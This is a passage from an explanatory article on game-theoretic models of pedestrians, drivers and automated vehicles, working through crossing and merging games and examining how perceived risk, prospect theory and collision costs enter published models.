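# How perceived risk, social pressure and inattention enter game models of road users

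## What does it mean to model a meeting on the road as a game?

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Road traffic involves many such decisions. A pedestrian at a kerb without a traffic light has to guess whether the approaching driver will slow down, and the driver has to guess whether the pedestrian will step out. Each guess is partly about what the other person is guessing. Since the late 1990s, transport researchers have modelled such meetings as games, first for cars joining a motorway and later for people crossing a street and for automated vehicles. Many of these models contain psychological terms, which represent something a road user feels, believes or attends to, such as fear of a collision or distraction. A small game, worked out in full, shows where such a term can go.

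### A crossing game in seconds

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a number, called a utility, for each player under every combination of actions. The more a player likes an outcome, the higher its utility for that player. A table of all the utilities is a payoff matrix.

Suppose a pedestrian and a driver reach an unmarked crossing at about the same moment. Each can go or wait, and each has to choose before seeing what the other does. Utilities here are negative seconds of delay. If only one goes, that person loses nothing and the other loses the time spent waiting, which is 3 seconds for the pedestrian and 4 for the driver, who has to brake and pick up speed again. If both wait, each loses their own waiting time plus 1 second while they sort out who moves. If both go, they collide and each loses 99. That loss is far too small for a real collision, but it keeps the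 arithmetic simple.

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −99, −99 | 0, −4 |
| Pedestrian waits | −3, 0 | −4, −5 |

In each cell the pedestrian's utility comes first.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The crossing game has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, the pedestrian goes and the driver waits. Waiting would lower the pedestrian's payoff from 0 to −4, and going would lower the driver's from −4 to −99. In the other, the driver goes and the pedestrian waits, and again either would do worse by changing alone. When both wait, either could do better by going, so that outcome is unstable. The matrix doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur, but a zebra crossing, local habit or who looks more determined might.

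The crossing game closely resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. In both games, the stable outcomes are those where exactly one player gives way. The games differ slightly when both players hold back. In textbook Chicken, a player who swerves does better if the other swerves too, whereas a person who waits at a crossing does slightly worse if the other also waits, because the road stays empty while they wait.

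There is also a third equilibrium, a mixed one, in which each player chooses at random with a set probability. Write *p* for the probability that the pedestrian goes. A driver who goes then expects

−99*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = −99*p*

and a driver who waits expects

−4*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = *p* − 5.

Randomising only makes sense for the driver when going and waiting have the same expected payoff, because otherwise the driver would always choose the better option. So −99*p* = *p* − 5, which gives 100*p* = 5 and *p* = 5%, or (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) in terms of the original losses. The same steps for the pedestrian, with *q* as the probability that the driver goes, give −99*q* = *q* − 4, and so *q* = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 4%.

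The pedestrian's 5% depends on the driver's losses, and the driver's 4% on the pedestrian's, because each probability is the one that makes the other player indifferent. If the pedestrian is late for a train, so that waiting counts as a loss of 6 seconds instead of 3, the pedestrian still goes 5% of the time in the new mixed equilibrium, but the driver's probability rises from 4% to 7%. This looks backwards as psychology, and anyone who adds a term for hurry or fear to a payoff matrix and then solves for the mixed equilibrium will get the same effect.

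Published models have the same property. Kalantari (2023), in *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models*, works through a crossing matrix by Wu and colleagues in which the payoffs combine a risk term with the time each party needs. The resulting formula for the probability that the pedestrian goes contains the vehicle's time and leaves out the pedestrian's. (Kalantari calls the two pure equilibria "dominant strategies", which is not the usual meaning. A dominant action is best whatever the other player does, and here neither going nor waiting is.)

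Pedestrians at a kerb probably don't choose at random, and the mixed equilibrium doesn't require them to. We can read the 5% as the share of pedestrians who go while the rest wait. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a mixed equilibrium can also emerge among players who never randomise, as long as each has slightly different payoffs that the others can't see.

With these probabilities, both players wait in 91.2% of meetings and both go in 0.2%, or one meeting in 500. The pedestrian expects to lose 3.96 seconds and the driver 4.95. Both would do better in either pure equilibrium, where even the one who waits loses only 3 seconds (the pedestrian) or 4 (the driver), because the other is certain to go. Modellers still use the mixed equilibrium because it predicts how often each outcome occurs. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous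 Vehicles*, wanted an accident rate for cyclists meeting cars at a zebra crossing, and they used mixed equilibria because players in a pure one do the same thing every time.

### What the numbers mean

Only differences between a player's utilities matter in these calculations. The driver gains 5 by going when the pedestrian waits and loses 95 by going when the pedestrian goes, so the pedestrian's probability of going is 5/(5 + 95). Adding 100 to all of the driver's utilities leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying them all by 60 scales both differences equally, so the probability stays the same. The zero point and unit of utility are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Because the driver's utilities can be rescaled without rescaling the pedestrian's, a payoff matrix alone can't show that a collision is worse for one of them than for the other.

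The sizes of the differences between payoffs matter for a mixed equilibrium, whereas a pure equilibrium needs only a ranking of outcomes. Michieli and Badia set their payoffs by hand: −500 for a cyclist who rides out and gets hit, 20 for riding across in front of a car that stops, 8 for yielding to a human driver who keeps going and 6 for yielding to one who stops. In the mixed equilibrium, the human driver must keep going with probability 7/261, about 2.7%, to make the cyclist indifferent between riding and yielding. If the collision payoff were −1,000, that probability would be about 1.4%. Michieli and Badia say that the resulting values depend on the payoffs they chose, and they reran the simulation with noise added to the payoffs to check that the general trend held.

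Measuring in seconds removes part of this freedom. Zero now means passing without delay, and one unit is one second of the player's own waiting. The 99 means that the player would accept up to 99 seconds of delay to avoid a certain collision, or 0.99 seconds to avoid a 1% chance of one. An observer could in principle check this, which would be hard to do for −500. But using this scale assumes that a 6-second wait is exactly twice as bad as a 3-second wait. It also doesn't make the two players comparable, because a second in the rain and a second in a heated car may not be equally unpleasant.

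### Where psychology can enter

The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* splits Nash equilibrium into two conditions: each player's action is optimal given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. If play is not in equilibrium, at least one player has chosen badly or is mistaken about the others. Psychology can enter a model in three places: the players' beliefs about each other, the rule that turns payoffs into choices, and the payoffs themselves.

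In the crossing game, all three appear in one expression. If a pedestrian believes the driver will go with probability *q*, going is better than waiting by 4 − 100*q* seconds.

A term in the payoffs changes the constants. Dread of the car would raise the 100, and impatience would raise the 4. A term in the beliefs changes *q*, and raising *q* from 2% to 6% turns an expected gain of 2 seconds from going into an expected loss of 2 seconds. The choice rule determines how the pedestrian acts on the value of the expression. A perfect maximiser goes whenever it is positive, however slightly. Under quantal response equilibrium, a widely used alternative, players choose the better action more often but not always, and expect the same of others.

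Researchers disagree about where a given psychological fact belongs in a game. Arbis's thesis, *Modelling the Strategic Interactions of Driver Manoeuvres*, puts risk attitude and risk perception in the payoff functions, which it keeps separate from the method of solving the game. Yet Arbis and Dixit (2019) use quantal response, a choice rule, to account for drivers' errors in perception, though they could equally have treated these as wrong beliefs. Models also differ in where they put attention. In Pedersen's early two-person model, in *Moral hazard in traffic games*, a road user's outcome depends on both players' levels of attention and their attitudes to aggression. In *To Signal or Not to Signal?*, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and colleagues (2025) instead have chance assign the driver on the main road full, partial or no attention before play begins, and the players' beliefs are about this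 kind of uncertainty.

Where a factor enters the model matters because very different causes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian stays on the kerb although drivers there go only 2% of the time. The pedestrian's collision cost may be above 199 seconds, or they may believe that drivers go 5% of the time. They may also have understood the situation and preferred to go, but hesitated.

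### From the on-ramp to the automated car

The history usually starts with Kita's study of merging at a motorway on-ramp in Japan, *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (1999). Earlier studies of merging had looked only at how the traffic already on the motorway affects the car that wants to join. Kita pointed out that the joining car also affects that traffic, since a through car often changes lanes to make room. Kita modelled the two drivers as players in a game, each trying to forecast the other's action and do the best for themselves, and studied it with videotaped traffic. The project's *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* describes how the payoffs depended on the driving environment, especially time to collision, so that the model could explain when and where along the ramp cars merged. Bitar and colleagues count it among the first game models of lane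 changing and note that Kita calibrated it on real-world data. The calibration distinguishes it from work such as *A Game Theoretic Model of Road Usage* (1998), which adapted the game of Chicken to the decision whether to use a road at all and derived a probability of use from the mixed equilibrium.

*A Game Theoretical Approach to Road Safety* (Pedersen, 2001) varied which kinds of road user meet and who moves first. The order of moves can decide the outcome, as in a Norwegian game by Bjørnskau that Michieli and Badia describe. A cyclist at a zebra crossing moves first and may yield, ride, or get off and walk. The only stable result is that the cyclist rides and the driver yields, even though the rules give priority only to a cyclist who walks.

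In 2014, Rune Elvik reviewed game-theoretic models of road user behaviour in the journal *Accident Analysis & Prevention*. Most models of two road users meeting were then simple one-shot games, like the crossing game above. A later review, *Autonomous vehicles in mixed-autonomy traffic* (2024), criticises Elvik's for neglecting differences of gender, age and experience. The criticism is fair, but it applies at least as much to a model that gives every driver the same four numbers. Since Elvik's review, researchers have added repeated play, players who reason only a few steps ahead, and beliefs that change as the other party moves. Wang, Wang and He (2026) still use the on-ramp game between a mainline driver and a merging driver in *Risk appetite-enhanced game-theoretic approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour*, but with separate payoffs for efficiency and safety and a term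 for risk appetite.

Much of the recent interest comes from people who build automated vehicles. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, describe vehicles designed to yield to everyone. In the crossing game such a vehicle has *q* = 0, so a pedestrian who has worked this out gains 4 seconds each time by stepping out, and the vehicle loses 4 seconds to each such pedestrian. On a busy street the vehicle may never get through, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Camara and Fox propose a turn-by-turn version of the game called Sequential Chicken, in which the vehicle occasionally does not yield and, even less often, hits someone. A regulator seems unlikely to approve that, but Camara and Fox allow that the threat could be something less unpleasant than a collision.

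Michieli and Badia got the same freezing result, then changed the rules instead. When they added a fine of 15 for crossing in front of an automated vehicle and somewhat altered other payoffs, the only equilibrium was for the cyclist to yield and the vehicle to go. Finding out whether real road users exploit cautious vehicles requires observation. In *Game over for automated vehicles?*, Hagenzieker, Laureshyn and Ivina (2022) found few studies of this when they set out to observe how people behaved around automated shuttle buses over time.

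Developers can also use these models to test a vehicle against simulated people before it meets real ones. Sarkar's thesis at the University of Waterloo proposes game models of human drivers for this purpose, and *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the same reason for modelling pedestrians. Kalantari and colleagues prefer game models to deep learning partly because one can inspect the parts and connect them to psychological theory. They also prefer game models to the older gap-acceptance models, because those ignore that the driver is making a decision too. The simulated pedestrians have to hesitate and misjudge about as often as real ones do, and the payoffs in seconds don't show how often that is.

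## How is perceived risk turned into a number in the payoffs?

Perceived risk is the danger a road user feels in a situation, and it may differ from the objective chance of a collision. In the crossing game, a player who goes at the same time as the other loses 99 seconds, however far away the car was when the pedestrian stepped out. But pedestrians are mildly worried by a car 6 seconds away and alarmed by one 3 seconds away, so a model of perceived risk needs a number that rises as the car comes closer. Cameras record positions and speeds but not feelings, so modellers usually calculate a stand-in for the feeling from those measurements and put it into the payoffs.

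### Stand-ins for felt danger

The simplest stand-in for perceived risk is 1 divided by the time to arrival, the number of seconds the car needs to reach the crossing point at its current speed. Wu and colleagues, whose crossing matrix Kalantari (2023) reproduces with slight changes, write it as the car's speed divided by its distance from the pedestrian, *k* = *v*/*l*. The two are equal at a steady speed. For example, a car 30 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second arrives in 3 seconds and has a *k* of 0.33. If it were 6 seconds away, *k* would be 0.17.

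Using *k* assumes a lot about how people perceive danger. Perceived danger has to grow faster as the car gets closer, since going from 6 seconds away to 5 adds 0.03 to *k* and going from 2 seconds to 1 adds 0.5. Speed and distance matter only through their ratio, so a car at 60 km/h and 50 metres has to feel exactly as dangerous as one at 30 km/h and 25 metres. A lorry has to feel no more dangerous than a small car. The driver and the pedestrian also get the same *k*, although only the pedestrian is likely to be seriously hurt.

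*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a game between a driver turning left across oncoming traffic and the nearest oncoming driver, and calculates safety directly from times. Each driver's safety score, where higher is safer, is their own time to the point where the paths cross plus the difference between the two drivers' times to that point. If the turning car is 4 seconds away and the oncoming car 6, the turning driver scores 4 + 2 = 6 and the oncoming driver 6 + 2 = 8. If both are 4 seconds away, each scores only 4. Unlike *k*, this score accounts for the fact that two people who reach the same spot at different times don't collide. But the score is linear in seconds, so one second less matters as much when a driver is 8 seconds away as when they are 2 seconds away.

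People don't see seconds, though. They see the image of a car getting bigger. Tian, Markkula and colleagues, in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, use the speed of that growth as their measure of danger. A car of width *w* at distance *Z* takes up a certain angle in the pedestrian's view, and if the car approaches at speed *v*, the angle grows at the rate

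*wv* / (*Z*² + *w*²/4).

For a car that isn't very close, this is roughly *w*/(*vT*²), where *T* is the time to arrival. Doubling the time therefore cuts the cue to a quarter, whereas *k* only halves. Doubling the speed at the same time to arrival halves the cue and leaves *k* unchanged. For a car 1.95 metres wide, the numbers are:

| Speed | Time to arrival | Distance | *k* (per second) | Growth of visual angle (radians per second) |
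|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3 s | 25 m | 0.33 | 0.026 |
| 60 km/h | 3 s | 50 m | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| 30 km/h | 6 s | 50 m | 0.17 | 0.0065 |
| 60 km/h | 6 s | 100 m | 0.17 | 0.0032 |

When both cars are 50 metres away, the faster one looks more threatening, but when both are 3 seconds away, the slower one does because it is closer. Tian and colleagues cite earlier experiments that fit this pattern, in which more people crossed in front of the faster car when the time to arrival was the same. A model with *k* in the payoffs predicts no such difference. Judged only by the growth of its image, a car at 60 km/h and 3 seconds away looks about as threatening as a car at 30 km/h and 4.2 seconds away, so pedestrians who rely on this cue can underestimate the danger from the faster car.

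The inverse of time to arrival has a basis in vision, because dividing the growth rate of the visual angle by the angle itself gives almost exactly *v*/*l*. So *k* suits a pedestrian who responds to how fast the image grows relative to its size, but not one who responds to the growth rate alone. The psychologist DeLucia, whose work Tian and colleagues draw on, has suggested that people may rely on cues to collision time when the vehicle is near or easy to see, and on the angle and its growth rate when it is far away or hard to see. If so, no single formula will work at all distances.

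A doctoral thesis from Leeds by Wang (2026) offers a rival explanation of the observed effects of speed and time to arrival that doesn't involve feelings. It models pedestrians as making nearly the best decisions they can with noisy vision. In this account, the speed effect comes from uncertainty about where the car is and how fast it is going. The effect would then belong in the pedestrian's beliefs, and a modeller who built it into the payoffs would be mistaking perceptual uncertainty for a preference.

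Perceived risk may also depend on other cars. In Tian and colleagues' model, pedestrians are reluctant to accept a gap if it looks at least as dangerous as one they have already rejected, or if the next gap looks no worse. Adding these two rules clearly improved the model's predictions of when people crossed in a pedestrian simulator. A payoff matrix for one pedestrian and one car cannot include either rule, because both rules compare one gap with another.

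### From a danger of conflict to a danger of going

This is Wu and colleagues' matrix in Kalantari's version, again with the pedestrian's payoff first:

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −*k* − *act*ₚ, −*k* − *act*ᵥ | *k* + *at*ₚ, *k* − *at*ᵥ |
| Pedestrian waits | *k* − *at*ₚ, *k* + *at*ᵥ | *k* − *at*ₚ, *k* − *at*ᵥ |

*t*ₚ is the time the pedestrian needs to cross and *t*ᵥ is the time the car needs to arrive. The multiplier *c* makes time count for more when both go, because both then have to stop suddenly. "Both go" therefore means hard braking in this matrix, whereas in the crossing game it means a crash. The weight *a* sets how much time counts against danger. Since *k* is measured per second and the times are in seconds, *a* also converts between the two. If *a* is 0.1, the difference between a car 6 seconds away and a car 3 seconds away, which is 0.17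 in *k*, is worth 1.7 seconds. If *a* is 0.5, it is worth a third of a second.

The plus signs look odd because a pedestrian who waits on the kerb gets +*k*, which makes waiting more pleasant the closer the car is. This could be read as relief. But subtracting *k* from every entry changes no choice, and it leaves *k* only in the entry where both go, which becomes −2*k* minus the time term. Danger therefore works like the 99 in the crossing game, except that it varies with the car's position. The payoffs include no penalty for the fright of a pedestrian who steps out in front of a driver who then stops.

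Kalantari and colleagues suspected that some of these payoffs didn't match what road users feel, and they made five changes. At an unmarked crossing, where they give the driver priority, the matrix becomes:

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −*nk* − *act*ₚ, −*k* − *act*ᵥ | −*nk* + *at*ᵥ, −*a*(*t*ᵥ + *t*ₚ) |
| Pedestrian waits | −*a*(*t*ᵥ + *t*ₚ), *k* + *at*ᵥ | −*amt*ₚ, −*amt*ᵥ |

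Waiting no longer has a risk term, presumably because a person standing on the kerb isn't in the car's way. Going without right of way now carries a penalty of *nk*, with *n* at least 1. This penalty was added because Wu's matrix is the same for marked and unmarked crossings, whereas under the British Highway Code drivers should give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing. Kalantari and colleagues treat crossing the unmarked road, which had no refuge in the middle, as something like jaywalking, so a pedestrian who goes there takes the penalty. At a zebra crossing, the penalty applies to a driver who goes.

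These two changes alter what the risk term stands for. The pedestrian on the unmarked road now loses *nk* for stepping out even if the driver waits. This makes the term closer to a feeling, since the fright comes before anyone knows whether the driver will stop. However, the player with priority still gets +*k* for going when the other waits, as in Wu's matrix. This did no harm there, because every outcome without a conflict had the same +*k*. Now that waiting no longer brings +*k*, a pedestrian on a zebra crossing gets a bonus for walking in front of a yielding car, and the bonus is larger the closer the car is.

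The remaining changes concern time. In Wu's matrix, a pedestrian who lets a car pass loses their own crossing time, *t*ₚ, even though they are waiting for the car. Kalantari and colleagues make the person who waits lose *t*ᵥ + *t*ₚ, the time for the car's approach plus the crossing. In their version, a pedestrian who goes first gains *t*ᵥ, the wait they avoided, instead of *t*ₚ.

When both wait, each loses their own time multiplied by *m*. This was meant to discourage stand-offs, because in Wu's matrix a person who waits gets the same payoff whether or not the other person moves. It doesn't quite work, because Kalantari and colleagues capped *m* at 1.4 when they fitted the model. If the pedestrian needs 3 seconds to cross, they lose at most 4.2*a* in a stand-off but at least 5*a* by letting the car go first, since *t*ᵥ was never below 2 seconds in the experiment. The driver also loses less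 in a stand-off, for every value of *t*ᵥ used, up to 6 seconds. Both players would therefore rather wait together than wait while the other goes, which reverses their preference in the crossing game.

The weight *a* also depends on how long the pedestrian has been waiting, *t*:

*a* = α / (1 + e^(δ(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *t*₀ is the longest wait people tolerate, which Kalantari says is usually 40 to 60 seconds in earlier research, and δ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. With *t*₀ = 50 and δ = 0.05, the weight on time is 0.88α after 10 seconds and 0.12α after 90. The model thus assumes that people who have waited longer care less about time and relatively more about danger. Wu and colleagues had assumed that waiting makes people impatient and bold. Kalantari and colleagues reversed this partly because of earlier evidence that patient pedestrians are cautious, and partly because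 they measured waiting differently, from the end of one trial to the tone that started the next. Participants spent that time standing in a laboratory, which may not feel like watching gaps in traffic go by. The evidence doesn't settle which assumption is right, as Tian and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found too little support for a linear link between waiting and risky crossing.

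In the mixed equilibrium of the new matrix, fear has the same effect as hurry did in the crossing game. A pedestrian who is more afraid of crossing without priority (a larger *n*) crosses just as often, and the driver yields more often.

### Weights that depend on the action

In Kalantari's matrix, danger counts for more when a person does something the rules discourage. Lian and colleagues go further and let the weight on danger depend on what both drivers do. The turning driver can slow down, hold speed or accelerate, and the oncoming driver has five such options, which makes 15 combinations. For each combination, a driver's payoff is a weighted sum of a safety score, an efficiency score (the negative of the time to the destination) and a score for traffic rules, which is 1 for the oncoming driver and 0.5 for the turning driver. The three weights add up to 1 but can differ between combinations.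 Lian and colleagues argue that a braking driver has a different sense of safety from an accelerating one.

A small neural network estimated the weights from drone recordings of two junctions beside a large garage in Florida. The 132 minutes of recordings contained 819 frames with a conflict between a turning and an oncoming car. When the oncoming driver held a steady speed, the turning driver's weight on safety was 0.66 for slowing down, 0.72 for holding speed and 0.40 for accelerating. Averaged over all combinations of the two drivers' actions, the weights on safety and efficiency were 0.51 and 0.24 for turning drivers, and 0.36 and 0.40 for oncoming drivers. With these weights, the model predicted just under 79% of both drivers' acceleration choices in the test data.

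The averages make sense, since the turning driver has to find a gap. The weights for single actions are harder to interpret. A driver deciding whether to brake or accelerate has to compare the two, but the model weights safety and efficiency differently for each action. Suppose both actions would lead to the same safety score of 0.8 and the same efficiency score of 0.5, and leave out the rules. Slowing down gets 0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.70, and accelerating gets 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.62. The driver prefers to slow down although the results are identical. The learned weight may therefore mean that drivers who brake care more about safety, or just that drivers in Florida often brake, for whatever reason, and the network was fitted to reproduce it.

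The safety and efficiency scores also overlap, because both include the time to the conflict point. A longer time raises the safety score but lowers the efficiency score, where it is part of the time to the destination. Before Lian and colleagues rescale the scores, the net weight on this time is therefore the safety weight minus the efficiency weight. For the average oncoming driver, that is 0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04, which is close to zero.

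The paper's own comparison suggests that the learned values have little effect on the resulting traffic. In 1,000 simulated encounters, the model with learned weights and learned precision had 19 collisions and took 9.11 seconds on average. The same model with its starting values, which put 0.5 on safety, 0.3 on efficiency and 0.2 on rules for every action, had 15 collisions and took 9.17 seconds.

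### Losses, gains and small probabilities

All these models treat a doubled danger score as twice as bad. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people choosing between gambles don't treat quantities or probabilities in this proportional way, and in 1979 they proposed prospect theory to describe how people do choose. Two parts of the theory matter for road users. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they give losses more weight than gains of the same size (loss aversion). They also act as if small probabilities were larger than they are (probability weighting).

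In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version, a gain of *x* has the value *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* has the value −2.25*x*^0.88. A gain of 4 seconds is then worth about 3.4, and a loss of 4 seconds about −7.6. A probability *p* of a loss gets the weight

*p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

With probability weighting, a 2% chance counts as 6.2%. In the crossing game, when drivers go 2% of the time, going beats waiting by 2 seconds without the weighting. With it, going is worth −6.2 and waiting about −3.9, so the pedestrian stays on the kerb. The curve in the value function favours going, because it shrinks the loss of 99 far more than the loss of 4. Under the complete 1992 formulas, waiting is still slightly better, at −7.5 against −8.0 for going.

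Loss aversion does not affect this result because every payoff in the crossing game is zero or a loss, and multiplying them all by 2.25 changes no choice. It would matter if a pedestrian already expected to wait 4 seconds and saw going first as a gain of 4 seconds. The zero point is arbitrary in ordinary game theory, but prospect theory requires the modeller to choose one, and there is no obvious choice at a kerb. Tversky and Kahneman's numbers also come from 25 graduate students choosing between gambles for money.

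Hamdar, Talebpour and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral-Based Pedestrian Modeling Approach*, use prospect theory in a way that keeps the parts of perceived risk separate. A walker's utility for a movement is

(1 − *p*) × (value of the movement) − *p* × (collision weight) × (seriousness),

where *p* is the chance of bumping into someone. The collision weight differs from person to person, and the seriousness could depend on speed and on what the walker hits. Against this, *k* looks like three things in one: a guess at how likely a collision is, a measure of how bad it would be, and how much the person minds. The separation is only partly put to use so far. Hamdar and colleagues model walkers among other walkers, all going the same way, and set the seriousness to 1. Each walker also takes the others' movements as given, so their model isn't a game.

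### Merging drivers with a risk appetite

The merging study by Wang and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the most recent attempt to put prospect theory into a road game. The driver on the ramp merges or waits, and the driver on the motorway accelerates, does nothing or slows down. Each combination of actions gives each driver an efficiency gain, *G*, and a safety loss, *L*. The gain is e^(*b*/Δ*T*), where Δ*T* is the extra travel time compared with the fastest possible, so less delay means a larger gain. The loss is built from terms of the form e^(*b*/TTC), where TTC is the time to collision with a nearby car if neither changes speed. With *b* = 2.2, such a term is about 2.1 when the time to collision is 3 seconds and about 1.4 when it is 6 seconds.

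These terms never fall below 1, however far away the other cars are. A ramp driver who merges has two terms, one for the car behind and one for the car in front in the new lane, while a driver who waits has only one term. Merging therefore starts with about twice the safety loss of waiting, even on an empty motorway.

By risk appetite, Wang and colleagues mean the way a driver trades efficiency against safety. They represent it with a curve and a ratio. Gains count as β_G × *G*^α and losses as β_L × *L*^α, and loss aversion means that β_L is larger than β_G. The driver then weights the gain by η/(1 + η) and the loss by 1/(1 + η), where

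η = (β_L/β_G) × φ^α

and φ is the true weight of efficiency relative to safety. Substituting this into the payoff gives

β_L/(1 + η) × [(φ*G*)^α − *L*^α].

The loss-aversion ratio drops out of the brackets because the weighting function raises the weight on gains by exactly as much as loss aversion raises the value of losses. For example, with α = 1/2, φ = 1 and a loss-aversion ratio of 2, a loss of 4 counts as 4 and a gain of 4 counts as 2. The gain gets a weight of 2/3 and the loss 1/3, so both come to 4/3 and cancel. Loss aversion remains only in the factor in front of the brackets. That factor is the same for every action as long as φ is, so by the printed formulas loss aversion can't change the equilibria the model predicts.

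This matters because Wang and colleagues put their good results down to loss aversion. They used recordings of traffic on two Californian motorways, the US-101 in Los Angeles and the I-80 near San Francisco, with 1,571 and 1,568 merging decisions. They fitted the model to 70% of these and tested it on the rest, where it got 434 of 471 right on the US-101 and 434 of 470 on the I-80, about 92% each. They also compared it with three earlier merging games that have no prospect theory in them:

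| Model | Correct, US-101 | Correct, I-80 | Average timing error, US-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 91.5% | 92.0% | 1.7 s |
| Ali and colleagues (2019) | 82.5% | 84.7% | 3.7 s |
| Liu and colleagues (2007) | 79.3% | 79.2% | 6.1 s |
| Kita (1999) | 77.2% | 77.0% | 6.2 s |

The improvement is large, but the comparison can't show what caused it. The new model has 27 coefficients for sensitivity to time and danger, because each driver gets separate ones for each of the six combinations of actions. Lian and colleagues also let the coefficients vary in this way, and that may well explain more of the fit than anything from prospect theory. Wang and colleagues tried loss-aversion ratios of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, but not 1, so they had no version of their model without loss aversion to compare with. Accuracy varied somewhat between these ratios, and they took the better results at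 moderate values as a sign that drivers are moderately loss-averse. Since the ratio cancels, the variation more likely comes from the search for the 27 coefficients, which started from random points each time.

They do acknowledge that they inferred risk appetite from the movements of cars and measured nothing about the drivers themselves.

### Does the number follow the feeling?

Testing whether a kinematic measure (one calculated from speeds and positions) can stand for a feeling requires asking people what they feel. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) did this with 603 people. Each watched a virtual-reality video from the kerb of a single-lane road while nine automated trucks drove past at 20 km/h. The time between trucks grew from 2 seconds to 9, and participants pressed a button at the last moment when they felt it was safe to cross. They answered questions before the video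 about their usual behaviour as pedestrians and their trust in automated trucks, and afterwards about how risky crossing had seemed.

On average, people accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds, but about 10% accepted 3 seconds or less. Everyone saw the same trucks at the same speed with the same gaps, so *k* and the growth of the image were identical for all of them at every moment. Neither can explain why one person crossed at 3 seconds and another waited. Ye and colleagues found that reported risk had the strongest influence on the gap people accepted, and that trust and habits had much of their effect by changing how much risk people reported. People who trusted automated trucks more, or who admitted to more mistakes and aggressive behaviour as pedestrians, reported less risk.

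The order of the questions weakens this result. People rated the risk after they had chosen, and someone who has just accepted a 3-second gap has a reason to say it didn't seem dangerous. The sample was also three-quarters male and mostly under 35, and the trucks never reacted to anyone, so there was no second player. Still, it's hard to see how the question order could explain the spread in the gaps themselves.

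A modeller could give each person their own multiplier for *k*. Perceived risk would still rise and fall with the car's position, and only its strength would differ between people. The Leeds crossing experiment gives this some support. Kalantari reports that the car's movements did more to decide who went first at unmarked crossings than personality traits such as sensation seeking did. Ye and colleagues review a virtual-reality study of 200 young people in South Korea, in which Kwon and colleagues found that people who perceived more risk took longer to set off and then crossed in a hurry. A model that only lets people choose between going and waiting would miss part of this effect.

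In other studies from the same review, feeling and behaviour went in opposite directions. Woodman and colleagues had 28 people watch automated vehicles pass at fixed speeds and time gaps, either on an ordinary road with a pavement or in a shared space without markings. People felt less safe in the shared space but were more willing to accept short gaps there. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found that pedestrians who recognised a vehicle as automated reported more trust in it but were less inclined to cross in front of it. A multiplier estimated from crossing behaviour would have wrongly suggested that people felt safer in the shared space and trusted the automated vehicle less.

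## How many seconds of delay is a collision worth in the fitted models?

The crossing game treats a collision as equal to 99 seconds of delay, but that number is made up. Since 2018, researchers at the universities of Leeds and Lincoln have tried to measure it by watching people compete for the same stretch of floor or road and calculating which value best explains how readily they gave way. Their estimates range from zero to more than the data could measure. The most recent, from an experiment with a real automated vehicle, is 3 seconds.

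### Vehicles that always give way

The work started from the freezing robot problem. Automated minibuses on trial in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, stopped for anyone in front of them. After a few days some pedestrians seemed to have noticed, and about once every three hours somebody stepped out on purpose, according to *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021). *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) adds that some people did it for fun while the passengers were trying to get to work. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* points out that an automated vehicle is never drunk or distracted, so a pedestrian has less reason to be wary of it than of a human driver.

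In response, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) proposed the Sequential Chicken model in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* In this model, the vehicle sometimes does not give way. How often it should do this depends on how much people mind a collision, so researchers had to measure that.

### Sequential Chicken, turn by turn

Two players approach a crossing point at right angles, along paths divided into boxes. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move slowly (one box) or fast (two boxes). Nobody can swerve, signal or stop completely. The last two boxes of each path, numbered 1 and 0, form the crash zone, and if both players are in it at the same time, each suffers the collision cost. The zone is two boxes long because a fast player could otherwise jump over it.

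Write *v*(*y*, *x*) for what the two players can expect when they are *y* and *x* boxes away. Each pair of choices leads to a new position with a value of its own, so

*v*(*y*, *x*) = value of the game with entries *v*(*y*−1, *x*−1), *v*(*y*−1, *x*−2), *v*(*y*−2, *x*−1) and *v*(*y*−2, *x*−2),

where the value of a game is what the players expect at its Nash equilibrium. The equation defines each position by later ones, so one solves it backwards from the end.

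Suppose a turn lasts 1 second and a collision costs 3 seconds. A slow turn costs half a second, the time a fast player needs for the missing box. Both players are three boxes away. If both go fast, they land in box 1 together and collide. If both go slow, they are two boxes away, and from there every step takes both of them into the crash zone, so they lose half a second and collide anyway. One player's payoffs are therefore:

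| | Other goes slow | Other goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Player goes slow | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Player goes fast | 0 | −3 |

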